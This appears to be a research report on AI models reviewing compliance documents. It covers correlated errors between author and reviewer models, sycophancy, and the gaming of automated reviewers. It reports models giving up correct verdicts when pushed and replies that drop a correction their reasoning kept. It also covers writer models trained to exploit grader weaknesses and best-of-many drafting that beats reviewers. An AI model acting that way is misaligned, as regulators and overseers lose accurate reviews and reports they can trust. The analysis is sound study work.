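These studies suggest that some models have a specific preference for their own text, though usually a modest one, while others have no such preference or the opposite one. The evidence that models favour machine-written text over human text is stronger, at least for the models of 2024. This has hardly been tested on compliance documents. In AIReg-Bench, an OpenAI model wrote the excerpts and four OpenAI models were among the reviewers, but two of those were lenient and two strict, so a preference for text from the same developer's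 models can't have been the main influence.

Better writing is also a weak defence in compliance, since a clearer account of a restore is no better evidence that it took place.

### When both models are wrong

Two models have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured something closely related, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In one collection of results, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a larger collection with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

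A judge model without an answer key marks an answer correct if it would have given the same one, so it misses mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer or family. The judges also underestimated stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

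Some overlap is inevitable, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to remove it from the measurement. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by luck. The standard correction works like kappa:

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

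Goel and colleagues refined it to treat different wrong answers as disagreement and to take account of how confident each model was.

Nine models then marked the written answers of 39 others, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. After adjustment for accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't establish that similarity causes higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

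Newer studies have found overlapping errors in several other fields:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of this must come from the events themselves, since a real surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.
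- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and their errors correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67. Mistakes in the answer key could produce such a pattern, but removing the suspect questions changed little.
- *MortarBench* (2026) gave models two versions of the documents behind each question about a mortgage application. If GPT-5.5 was wrong on one version, it was 6.8 times as likely to be wrong on the other as when it had been right. For Gemini the figure was 10.7.

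The mortgage result is most relevant to a company that has one model check its own work. *MortarBench* attributes the repeated errors mainly to false beliefs in the models, though some questions may be harder than others. In either case, a second reading by the same model is far from independent of the first.

### Does the overlap grow as models improve?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy, compared each with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same, even after allowing for shared developers. This is a problem for review, because the faults that people find hardest to spot may also be the ones that strong models share.

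Newer studies still find the overlap, but they don't follow it up to the strongest current models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, holding capability fixed. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning failed together about as much as pairs whose answers differed least, with chance-corrected scores of 0.139 and 0.141. A buyer therefore can't assume that two models have different weaknesses because their answers differ in meaning.

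### How many faults get past both models?

Suppose that the author model and the reviewer model each miss a given fault with probability m. Let A be 1 if the author misses it and 0 if not, and let B be the same for the reviewer. Both have a mean of m and a variance of m(1 − m), so the correlation between them is

r = (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m)).

Rearranging this gives the chance that the fault survives both models:

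P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m).

If each model misses 20% of faults (m = 0.2) and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of cases. If their misses have a correlation of r = 0.6, this rises to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 13.6%.

| Correlation (r) | Faults that both models miss | Share of the author's misses that the reviewer also misses |
|---|---|---|
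| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The last column matters most, because a reviewer can only catch faults that are still in the document. Out of 1,000 possible faults, the author model leaves 200. An independent reviewer would catch 160 of them, but a reviewer with r = 0.6 would catch only 64. A test using faults chosen by people could correctly measure this reviewer's miss rate as 20%, even though the reviewer would miss 68% of the faults the author model leaves.

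The value of 0.6 is an illustration. The correlations for forecasts and estimates concern the size of numerical errors, not whether two models miss the same fault. Reviewing is also a different task from drafting, and often easier, so a model may spot something in a finished document that it overlooked while writing.

The correlation probably also depends on the type of fault. Any reviewer model with the design document, even GPT-4o, would easily catch the invented leakage figure of 10,500 in the Idaho draft. Omissions are probably harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that model judges tend to miss what an AI-written clinical note leaves out. A smaller set of its tests covered judges from a second model family. If an author model omits process validation, as Purolea's agent apparently did, the draft has no sentence about it for the reviewer to question.

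Better models can leave fewer faults in the documents while making the review less useful. If each model's miss rate, m, falls from 20% to 5% while the correlation between their misses, r, rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the share of faults that both models miss falls from 8.8% to about 4%. But the reviewer now misses 81% of the faults the author model misses, up from 44%. The improvement in the documents comes mostly from the author model.

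### What a reviewer from another developer changes

Reviewing with another developer's model removes any preference a model has for its own text, and should reduce favouritism towards closely related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this favouritism with judges that never scored their own answers, and reports that models from the judge's own family gained 3.4 to 8.4 points. A different model is also less likely to repeat errors peculiar to the model that helped write the document.

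Using a reviewer from a different developer won't remove a preference for machine-written prose that models from every developer share, or mistakes they all learned from similar training material. Studies differ on how much the developer matters for errors. In Kim and colleagues' smaller collection, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, while two models that were both well above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more than an average pair. In the larger collection, sharing a developer added nearly 7 points and sharing a basic design nearly 8. The small models that estimated quantities showed no clear family effect. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also found shared failures across families, and linked them to judges that approve too many of the other model's answers.

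Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

A company choosing a reviewer model may therefore have to weigh accuracy against difference. If the two models miss faults at different rates, a and b, the formula becomes

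P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Suppose again that the author model misses 20% of faults. One candidate reviewer misses 10% of all faults, but its misses correlate with the author model's at 0.6. Another misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1. The first would miss 46% of the faults the author model left in, while the second would miss 28% despite being less accurate overall.

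## Do reviewer models give way to the author?

A reviewer model may find a real fault and then withdraw the finding when somebody objects. Suppose it gives the payroll company's fourth-quarter entry a 1 because the entry has no date, machine or name. The compliance manager replies, "We test our backups every quarter. Please reconsider." The reply adds no evidence, so the mark should stay at 1. Raising it to 4 would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the person addressing it even when that makes its answers less accurate. Choosing a reviewer from a different developer doesn't solve this, because researchers have found sycophancy in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

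Most of the evidence comes from chatbots answering quiz questions. A few experiments on code, conference papers and audits are closer to compliance review, but none tests whether a reviewer model gives way to the author when reviewing a real compliance document.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the second model can learn to score agreement highly, and the training then makes the chatbot more likely to agree.

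In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. The team also found that five assistants of the time gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it. When the user doubted its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

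Newer work suggests that approval is only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on people's preferences. After the imitation stage, the models were on average already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The test most relevant here measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. All three models did worst on it before either stage, when they had only learned to continue text.

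Preference training can also pass sycophancy from one model to another when nobody is rewarding agreement. Developers often use two existing models, one to write the preferred answers and one to write the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the new model became more sycophantic the more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was relative to the other, even if the training conversations were neutral. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), people's preference for validating answers is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. So a developer who cleaned up the human ratings would probably reduce sycophancy but not eliminate it.

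### What the reviewer reads first

A compliance document usually states its conclusion before its evidence, so the reviewer model reads the author's preferred answer first. Sharma and colleagues tested a mild version of this in chat. When users suggested a wrong answer but added that they were really not sure, the models' accuracy fell by up to 27%.

The closest evidence from document review concerns computer code. Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models code along with extra information, such as who wrote it or that an earlier automated analysis had marked it safe. The extra information swayed all eight. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that these cues mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code, and had less effect on how well it distinguished good code from bad. In a compliance file, the equivalent would be a note that last year's audit found no problems.

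The cover page may also affect a model's review. *BiasScope* (2026) describes how judges score the same text differently when told in the prompt that it is the third improved draft or that experts have polished it. Many compliance documents start with a revision history and a list of approvers, which give much the same information.

The evidence on named authors is mixed. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave model judges 90 texts under various filenames. The judges slightly preferred texts labelled as written by people to those labelled as written by language models, and often gave the lowest marks to texts with no informative label. Many larger effects depended on the particular text and label, so a senior engineer's name might help one document and hurt another. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, attributing a text to the judge itself commonly raised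 the score, whoever had written it. Studies of authority in chat also conflict. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) cites one study in which an endorsement from a verified source reversed most of a model's correct answers, and another in which presenting the user as an expert made almost no difference.

### What happens when the author objects

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The objections included a simple "are you sure?", a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fake citation. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases. In 43.5% of cases they went from wrong to right, and in 14.7% from right to wrong.

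The 14.7% figure understates how often the models gave up correct answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the model was wrong to begin with. At least 43.5% of the answers must have started out wrong, so at most 56.5% started out right. The models therefore abandoned at least 14.7/56.5, or 26%, of their correct answers. However, *SycEval* counts every change as sycophancy, even when a model rightly accepts a valid correction.

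*SycEval* also found that objections worked slightly better when they came before the model's answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the early objections always named an alternative answer, but some of the later ones didn't. In their tests on small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. When early and late objections both named an answer, the late objection was more effective in three of five comparisons. If this holds for compliance review, an author's reply to a finding may bias the review more than the original document's claim of compliance.

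The form of an objection strongly affects whether a model gives way. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each a conflicting answer from another model. Sometimes the model saw both answers side by side and had to choose, and other times the conflicting answer came as a reply from the user. About half of the original answers were right. When the original was wrong, the conflicting answer was always right. The table gives averages for the eight models.

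| How the conflicting answer arrived | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original | 31% | 56% |
| User's reply, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| User's reply, formal, answer only | 16% | 32% |
| User's reply, "The answer should be…" | 76% | 93% |

The last two rows give only the other answer, without reasons. A formal request to assess that answer overturned 16% of the right answers, while a blunt assertion of it overturned 76%. Comparing the answers side by side gave the largest net gain in accuracy, and Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a dispute to the model as an evaluation in a new session.

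These models are now old, but recent ones still give way if the user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who firmly believes something false and argues for up to 25 turns, so every reversal was away from the truth. On questions with a false factual assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had given way on 25% within five turns and 65% within 25. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 42% and 74%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro 51% and 97%. These percentages include the 2% to 6% of questions on which the model was wrong from the start.

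In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then gave in at turn 12. In its written reasoning, the model called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply left the correction out. Where Tang and colleagues could read the models' reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed in which a model gave in. If a reviewer model gave in this way, a regulator who read only its final verdict would not know that it had worked out the right answer.

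Few companies would argue with a regulator for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are a better guide to compliance review. They are still an imperfect guide because they come from chat, where the model has no criteria to apply and no document to reread.

### An audit under pressure

Wang's experiment is much closer to compliance review. Each model played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer and estimated how much money the company should set aside, for example to cover customers who might never pay. In one case the company had set aside $850,000, but the audit team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million.

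The partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO) then disputed the model's estimate without giving a reason. The objector said the estimate was either too high, which pushed the model towards the company's own figure, or too low. For comparison, a neutral message just asked the model to confirm or revise its assessment.

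The table shows how often seven of the twelve versions Wang tested changed their estimates.

| Model | Neutral message | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | CFO: "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 17% | 94% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 11% | 44% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
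| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 94% | 100% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 8% | 100% | 100% | 8% |

Most of these models resisted the client and followed their own boss much more readily. The GPT-6 models and Opus gave way mainly when pushed towards caution, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved in whichever direction the partner pushed. The reviewer from another firm moved the estimates at least about as much as the colleague did, so the effect seems to depend on whether the person objecting had a stake in the result. The cases have no correct estimate, so the experiment can't show whether the changes made the estimates more accurate.

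When a model changed its estimate, it usually worked out a new figure from the case materials and didn't mention the person who had objected. Someone who read only the final explanation would see accounting reasoning and no sign of pressure.

### When the reviewer works for the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that human auditors may believe future work or continued access depends on favourable findings, which gives them a reason to be generous. A model has no fees to lose, but the company under review may choose the model and write its prompt.

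Wang tested a version of this by having the CFO mention that the company would soon be hiring and was impressed with the model's work. The hint didn't make any of the models more compliant than the same objection without it. GPT-6 Astra referred the matter to a superior every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 97% of trials. "The remark about recruiting me is a self-interest threat to my independence," Opus wrote in one trial. When the partner hinted at a promotion instead, Opus never called it a threat. The hints also made the models change their estimates less, but an irrelevant remark of the same length had some of the same effect.

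These results apply to a model that plays an outside auditor. When a company uses a model to check its own documents before an inspection, the person who objects is a manager or colleague, and the models in Wang's experiment tended to follow managers and colleagues. The CFO's poor results therefore offer little reassurance to a company that relies on an internal reviewer.

### Leniency and poor judgement

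A developer or regulator might respond to all this by telling the reviewer model to be stern. To see what that can achieve, suppose that a reviewer's scores for deficient files average 0 and its scores for sound files average 1.5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The share of each group that passes is

Φ(average score − pass mark),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

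| Reviewer | Pass mark | Sound files that pass | Deficient files that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.25 | 89% | 40% |
| Stern | 1.0 | 69% | 16% |
| More discerning (sound files average 2.5) | 1.25 | 89% | 11% |

A stern prompt moves the reviewer from the first row to the second. The reviewer then rejects 24 more of every 100 deficient files, but also 20 more of every 100 sound ones. That trade may suit a nuclear plant but not a payroll company. The reviewer is no better at telling deficient files from sound ones, which would require the wider gap between averages in the third row. A real stern prompt can also make the reviewer worse at ranking documents, as the "harsh but fair" prompt did with GPT-4o in AIReg-Bench.

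Applying the same formula to Kim and Khashabi's averages suggests that blunt assertion also works mainly by making models more willing to change their answers, whether or not the challenge is right. The gap between their responses to right and wrong challenges is about 0.6 when they compare the answers side by side and 0.8 when the user asserts one. The models distinguished right challenges from wrong ones about equally well in both cases, but were far readier to change their answers after an assertion. This calculation is rough because the averages combine eight very different models.

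Sycophancy is harder to correct than ordinary leniency because it lowers the pass mark only for authors who object. Suppose the stern reviewer switches to the lenient mark when an author objects to a rejection, and half of the rejected authors object. The share of deficient files that pass then rises from 16% to 28%. Raising the mark for everyone would mostly penalize authors who accepted the first decision.

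### When a reviewer should change its mind

If the payroll company answers the finding with a dated restoration log, a ticket number and the server's own records, the reviewer should raise the mark. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy in ten-turn conversations, therefore counts it as a failure if a model ignores good new evidence. In Wang's study, when the company backed its explanation with evidence (a signed agreement, a schedule of later events and an approval memo), most models moved their estimates a long way towards the company's figure before anyone had objected.

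Human reviewers of scientific papers change their minds fairly often. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that 29.7% of reviews had a different overall score after the authors replied. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, replies with evidence were more likely to raise scores than vague ones, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025). Model reviewers seem less selective about which replies they accept. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two models gave way to confident replies without evidence. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), model reviewers became less accurate after reading the authors' replies, possibly because they deferred too much.

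A reviewer that looks too hard for faults can report ones that don't exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected correct code because of imagined crashes, or because they judged it too slow when nobody had asked for speed. The rate of false rejections varies a lot between models. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), one DeepSeek model flagged 47% of correct database queries as defective, while OpenAI's o3-mini flagged none. The test had only 15 correct queries.

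Some criticisms that seem invented are real faults that the experts left off their list. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 criticisms of scientific papers that matched nothing in the experts' notes. Of these, 13 were wrong, 20 repeated limitations already stated in the papers, and 67 were valid or at least plausible.

Adding more critics doesn't reliably expose the invented faults. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case where more than 80 AI agents, some instructed to attack the finding, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw. The researchers ran a single test on the software and found that the flaw did not exist.

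## What happens when documents are written to pass an automated review?

A company that expects a regulator to use a reviewer model can run its own document through a similar model first. At a 2026 conference, FDA officials told companies to expect the agency to apply AI to their submissions. In *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, Turow, writing for the law firm Skadden, advises companies that the FDA regulates to run submissions through AI before filing them, so they can deal with whatever the agency's tools are likely to flag. Some manufacturers are already building tools to check their own submissions.

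This is sensible advice, much like asking a colleague to read a draft. But Marino and colleagues warn that developers could also "game" model reviewers by manipulating their technical documentation until it gets the verdict they want. A developer doing this can start with the same prompt as one who only wants feedback on a draft.

### From fixing gaps to deceiving the reviewer

Suppose the payroll company runs its backup file through a reviewer model, which flags that nothing in the file shows a restore of the document store. An engineer restores the document store and logs the result, and the score rises because the company has now done the restore. If the model instead flags an entry that lacks a name, and the company adds the right one, only the text has changed, but this is still an improvement because an auditor now knows whom to ask.

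The model also gives the fourth-quarter entry a 1. The company could find out whether anyone tested the backups that quarter, or it could have the author model rewrite the entry until a version gets a 4. The second can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A compliance manager with a deadline may type "fix everything the reviewer flagged" and file the result. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault's tool, which can rewrite the texts it fails, automates a short version of this loop.

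A software vendor that drafts documents for thousands of companies could go further and train its author model on a reviewer model's scores. The author model would then write high-scoring documents on the first attempt, and customers might never know that it was exploiting the reviewer's weaknesses. In the most extreme case, a company deliberately writes a document to deceive the reviewer, which is much closer to lying to an inspector than to redrafting.

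Redrafting alone can get a deficient file past a stern reviewer. The one in the earlier example passes 16% of deficient files. If its errors on different versions of a file were independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes would be 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, and with ten versions it would be 83%. The real chances are usually lower, because a reviewer that detects a missing restore in one version will probably detect it in the next. But a company with its own copy of the reviewer can try hundreds of versions in an afternoon, and the regulator sees only the last one.

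### The best of 16 drafts

Instead of stopping at the first pass, a company can write many drafts and submit the one with the highest score. Each score has two parts:

score = quality + reviewer's error.

The draft with the highest score is probably better than average, but it probably also got lucky with the reviewer. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it is due to quality and how much to luck.

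Suppose the drafts' quality and the reviewer's errors are unrelated and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.236. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores on average 1.766 × 2.236, or about 3.95, above the average draft.

Quality accounts for one fifth of this rise, the same as its share of the variance in the scores, 1²/(1² + 2²). The winning draft is therefore about 0.79 better than average, and the remaining 3.16 of the rise is error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same reasoning to predict how far AI systems that rewrite their own instructions will overestimate their progress.

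| Drafts | Rise in the winner's score | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

"Quality" here means the quality of the document. If all 16 drafts describe the same backups and differ only in wording, the company's compliance is the same whichever draft it submits. The scores now have a standard deviation of 2, and the winner still scores 3.53 above average, but none of that rise reflects better compliance.

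Scoring each draft several times and averaging the scores would help only a little. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's error into random noise and biases, such as higher scores for long answers. Averaging removes the noise but not the biases, so a company that picks the highest-scoring draft will tend to pick the one that benefits most from them.

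In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them itself. Zhou ran hidden tests to see which programs worked. When the model had only one program per problem, it accepted about 47%, and 27% worked. When it could choose from all 16, it accepted about 88% of its choices, and 29% worked. A larger Qwen judge did better on the same programs, but its acceptance rate was still 38 percentage points higher than the share that worked.

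Selection can bring real gains too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), model judges chose among several answers to open-ended questions, and a separate model graded their choices. The chosen answers scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when the judges had four to choose from, and 17.2 points higher when they had 40. The grader came from the same family as one of the two judges, so those two models may favor some of the same answers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

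Picking the draft that a judge scores highest helps only if the drafts differ in substance and the judge can detect the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top mark, the choice is effectively random and the average quality is 0.74. The same judge's scores could still correlate well with true quality overall, because it can tell easy questions from hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's close agreement with the lawyers in AIReg-Bench was measured on excerpts about many different systems and faults, so it doesn't show that Gemini could pick the most accurate of 16 descriptions of the same system.

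### When the score rises and quality falls

In practice, writing more drafts can lower quality, although in the table above it always improves quality a little. Overoptimisation means optimising a score so heavily that it keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how this depends on the number of drafts.

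They studied reward models, the scoring models used in RLHF. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the truth. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models to imitate it, used a small one to pick the best of n answers, and checked what the large one thought of the winner. The winner's true score followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

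R is the gain in the true score over an unselected answer. The distance d measures how far selection moves the chosen answers from what the writer normally produces. It is 0 when there is one answer to choose from, about 1.35 when there are 16 and about 3.16 when there are 60,000. The coefficient α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows.

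The curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing from 16 answers gives a gain of 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 by 60,000, even though the small reward model's score rises throughout.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it and found that it held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data improved true scores. A larger writer benefited less from selection but did not overoptimise more.

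The fall in quality also suggests that the scorer has systematic weaknesses which the highest-scoring answers exploit. Gao and colleagues point out that if the errors were random, followed a bell curve and had nothing to do with quality, the true score would keep rising with the measured one. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 period, so their values of α and β are of little use for predicting how a reviewer in use today would behave. The same rise and fall also appears in much newer work.

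### Writers trained on a reviewer's scores

Several 2026 studies trained a model to score well on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that is the closest laboratory equivalent of a compliance checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions while another model marked each criterion as met or not met. Three stronger models from different developers also marked the answers, but their marks were not used in training.

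When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the writing model learned to exploit it. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. With gpt-oss-120b, a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or covered the right topic without making the required point. In a compliance review, this would be like accepting a test log with only a date when the rule requires a date and a signature. The better marker made these kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

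Improving the grader didn't fix the rubric, though. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the three strong models preferred the trained writer's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained writer's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. These judges are also models and may share blind spots, but the same panel gave both verdicts.

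Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation that should concern anyone who writes compliance checklists. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% depended on whether statements were true or on leaving something out. Listing what a document must contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The AI Act's Annex IV is mostly a list of things to include, and a model trained to satisfy such a list might well produce something like the 90-page reply that missed the point of the MHRA's inspection.

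Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was right stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason at length, the share it accepted was only about 9 to 13 percentage points higher than the share that was right.

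The gap was smaller partly because a pass rate can exceed the true success rate by at most the share of wrong answers. In an industry where most companies comply, the pass rate will therefore be close to the true compliance rate even if every non-compliant company passes.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a trained writer model can get even strong model judges to give worthless text high scores.

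### Company filings after machines began to read them

The best evidence from real disclosures predates ChatGPT. Companies listed in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors increasingly use software to read them. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) counts about 361,000 machine downloads of these reports in 2003 and 165 million in 2016. A visitor counted as a machine if it collected more than 50 companies' filings in a day or identified itself as a web crawler.

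Much of this software counted negative words. Until 2011 the usual list came from a general Harvard dictionary, which treats words such as "liability" as negative even though they are routine in finance. That year the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial documents. It became a standard tool, and companies could use it to see which words were likely to count against them.

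Cao and colleagues used the new list as a natural experiment, comparing companies whose earlier filings had attracted many machine downloads with companies whose filings had attracted few, before and after 2011. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between the companies and any trend that affected all of them. The Harvard list was a further check, because a company that had simply become more cheerful should have cut negative words from both lists.

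The two groups moved together until 2011 and then diverged. After 2011, a company with one standard deviation more machine downloads used about 0.1 fewer negative words from the new list per 100 words of text, a drop of about 5% from the average of 1.63. Use of words on the Harvard list did not fall in the same way, which suggests that some companies replaced words on the new list with synonyms. Across all the filings, the words whose use fell most in percentage terms included "restatement", "misstatement", "late" and "omitted".

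Some of these words may have become rarer because companies had less bad news after the financial crisis. Cao and colleagues therefore adjusted for accounting restatements, restructurings and forced changes of chief executive, and the result held. They found a similar pattern after Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018. Companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI made larger cuts in the number of sentences that BERT classed as negative.

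An effect of 5% is modest, and choosing a milder word is legal. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut fewer negative words, so the threat of liability seems to restrain this behaviour. Companies that were about to raise money cut more. According to the study, the word list also became worse at predicting share returns after 2011. This is consistent with companies avoiding the listed words, although published trading signals often weaken anyway once investors start using them.

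These companies had to guess which software would read their filings and how it would use the result. A company that can run a reviewer model on its own draft gets an exact score in seconds, so the effect on compliance documents could be much larger.

### Changing the criteria, the reviewer or the test

One defence is to keep changing the criteria that determine the score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a trick for satisfying any one criterion would raise the score only some of the time. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered science questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a stronger, separate judge. With a fixed rubric, Claude's score for the answers peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%, while GPT-4o-mini's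 score kept rising. When about half of the criteria were dropped at each step, Claude's score peaked at 69.8% and ended near 53%.

The gain averaged 7 percentage points in science and 2 in medicine over the last third of training. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria made the results slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left. Dropping criteria at random therefore slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping at the peak would have helped far more, but that requires a judge good enough to identify it.

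A regulator would find it hard to copy this, because Yang and colleagues controlled every score that the writer received. A company that knows the full list of criteria can use its own model to test drafts against all of them, so selecting criteria at random on the day of the review changes little.

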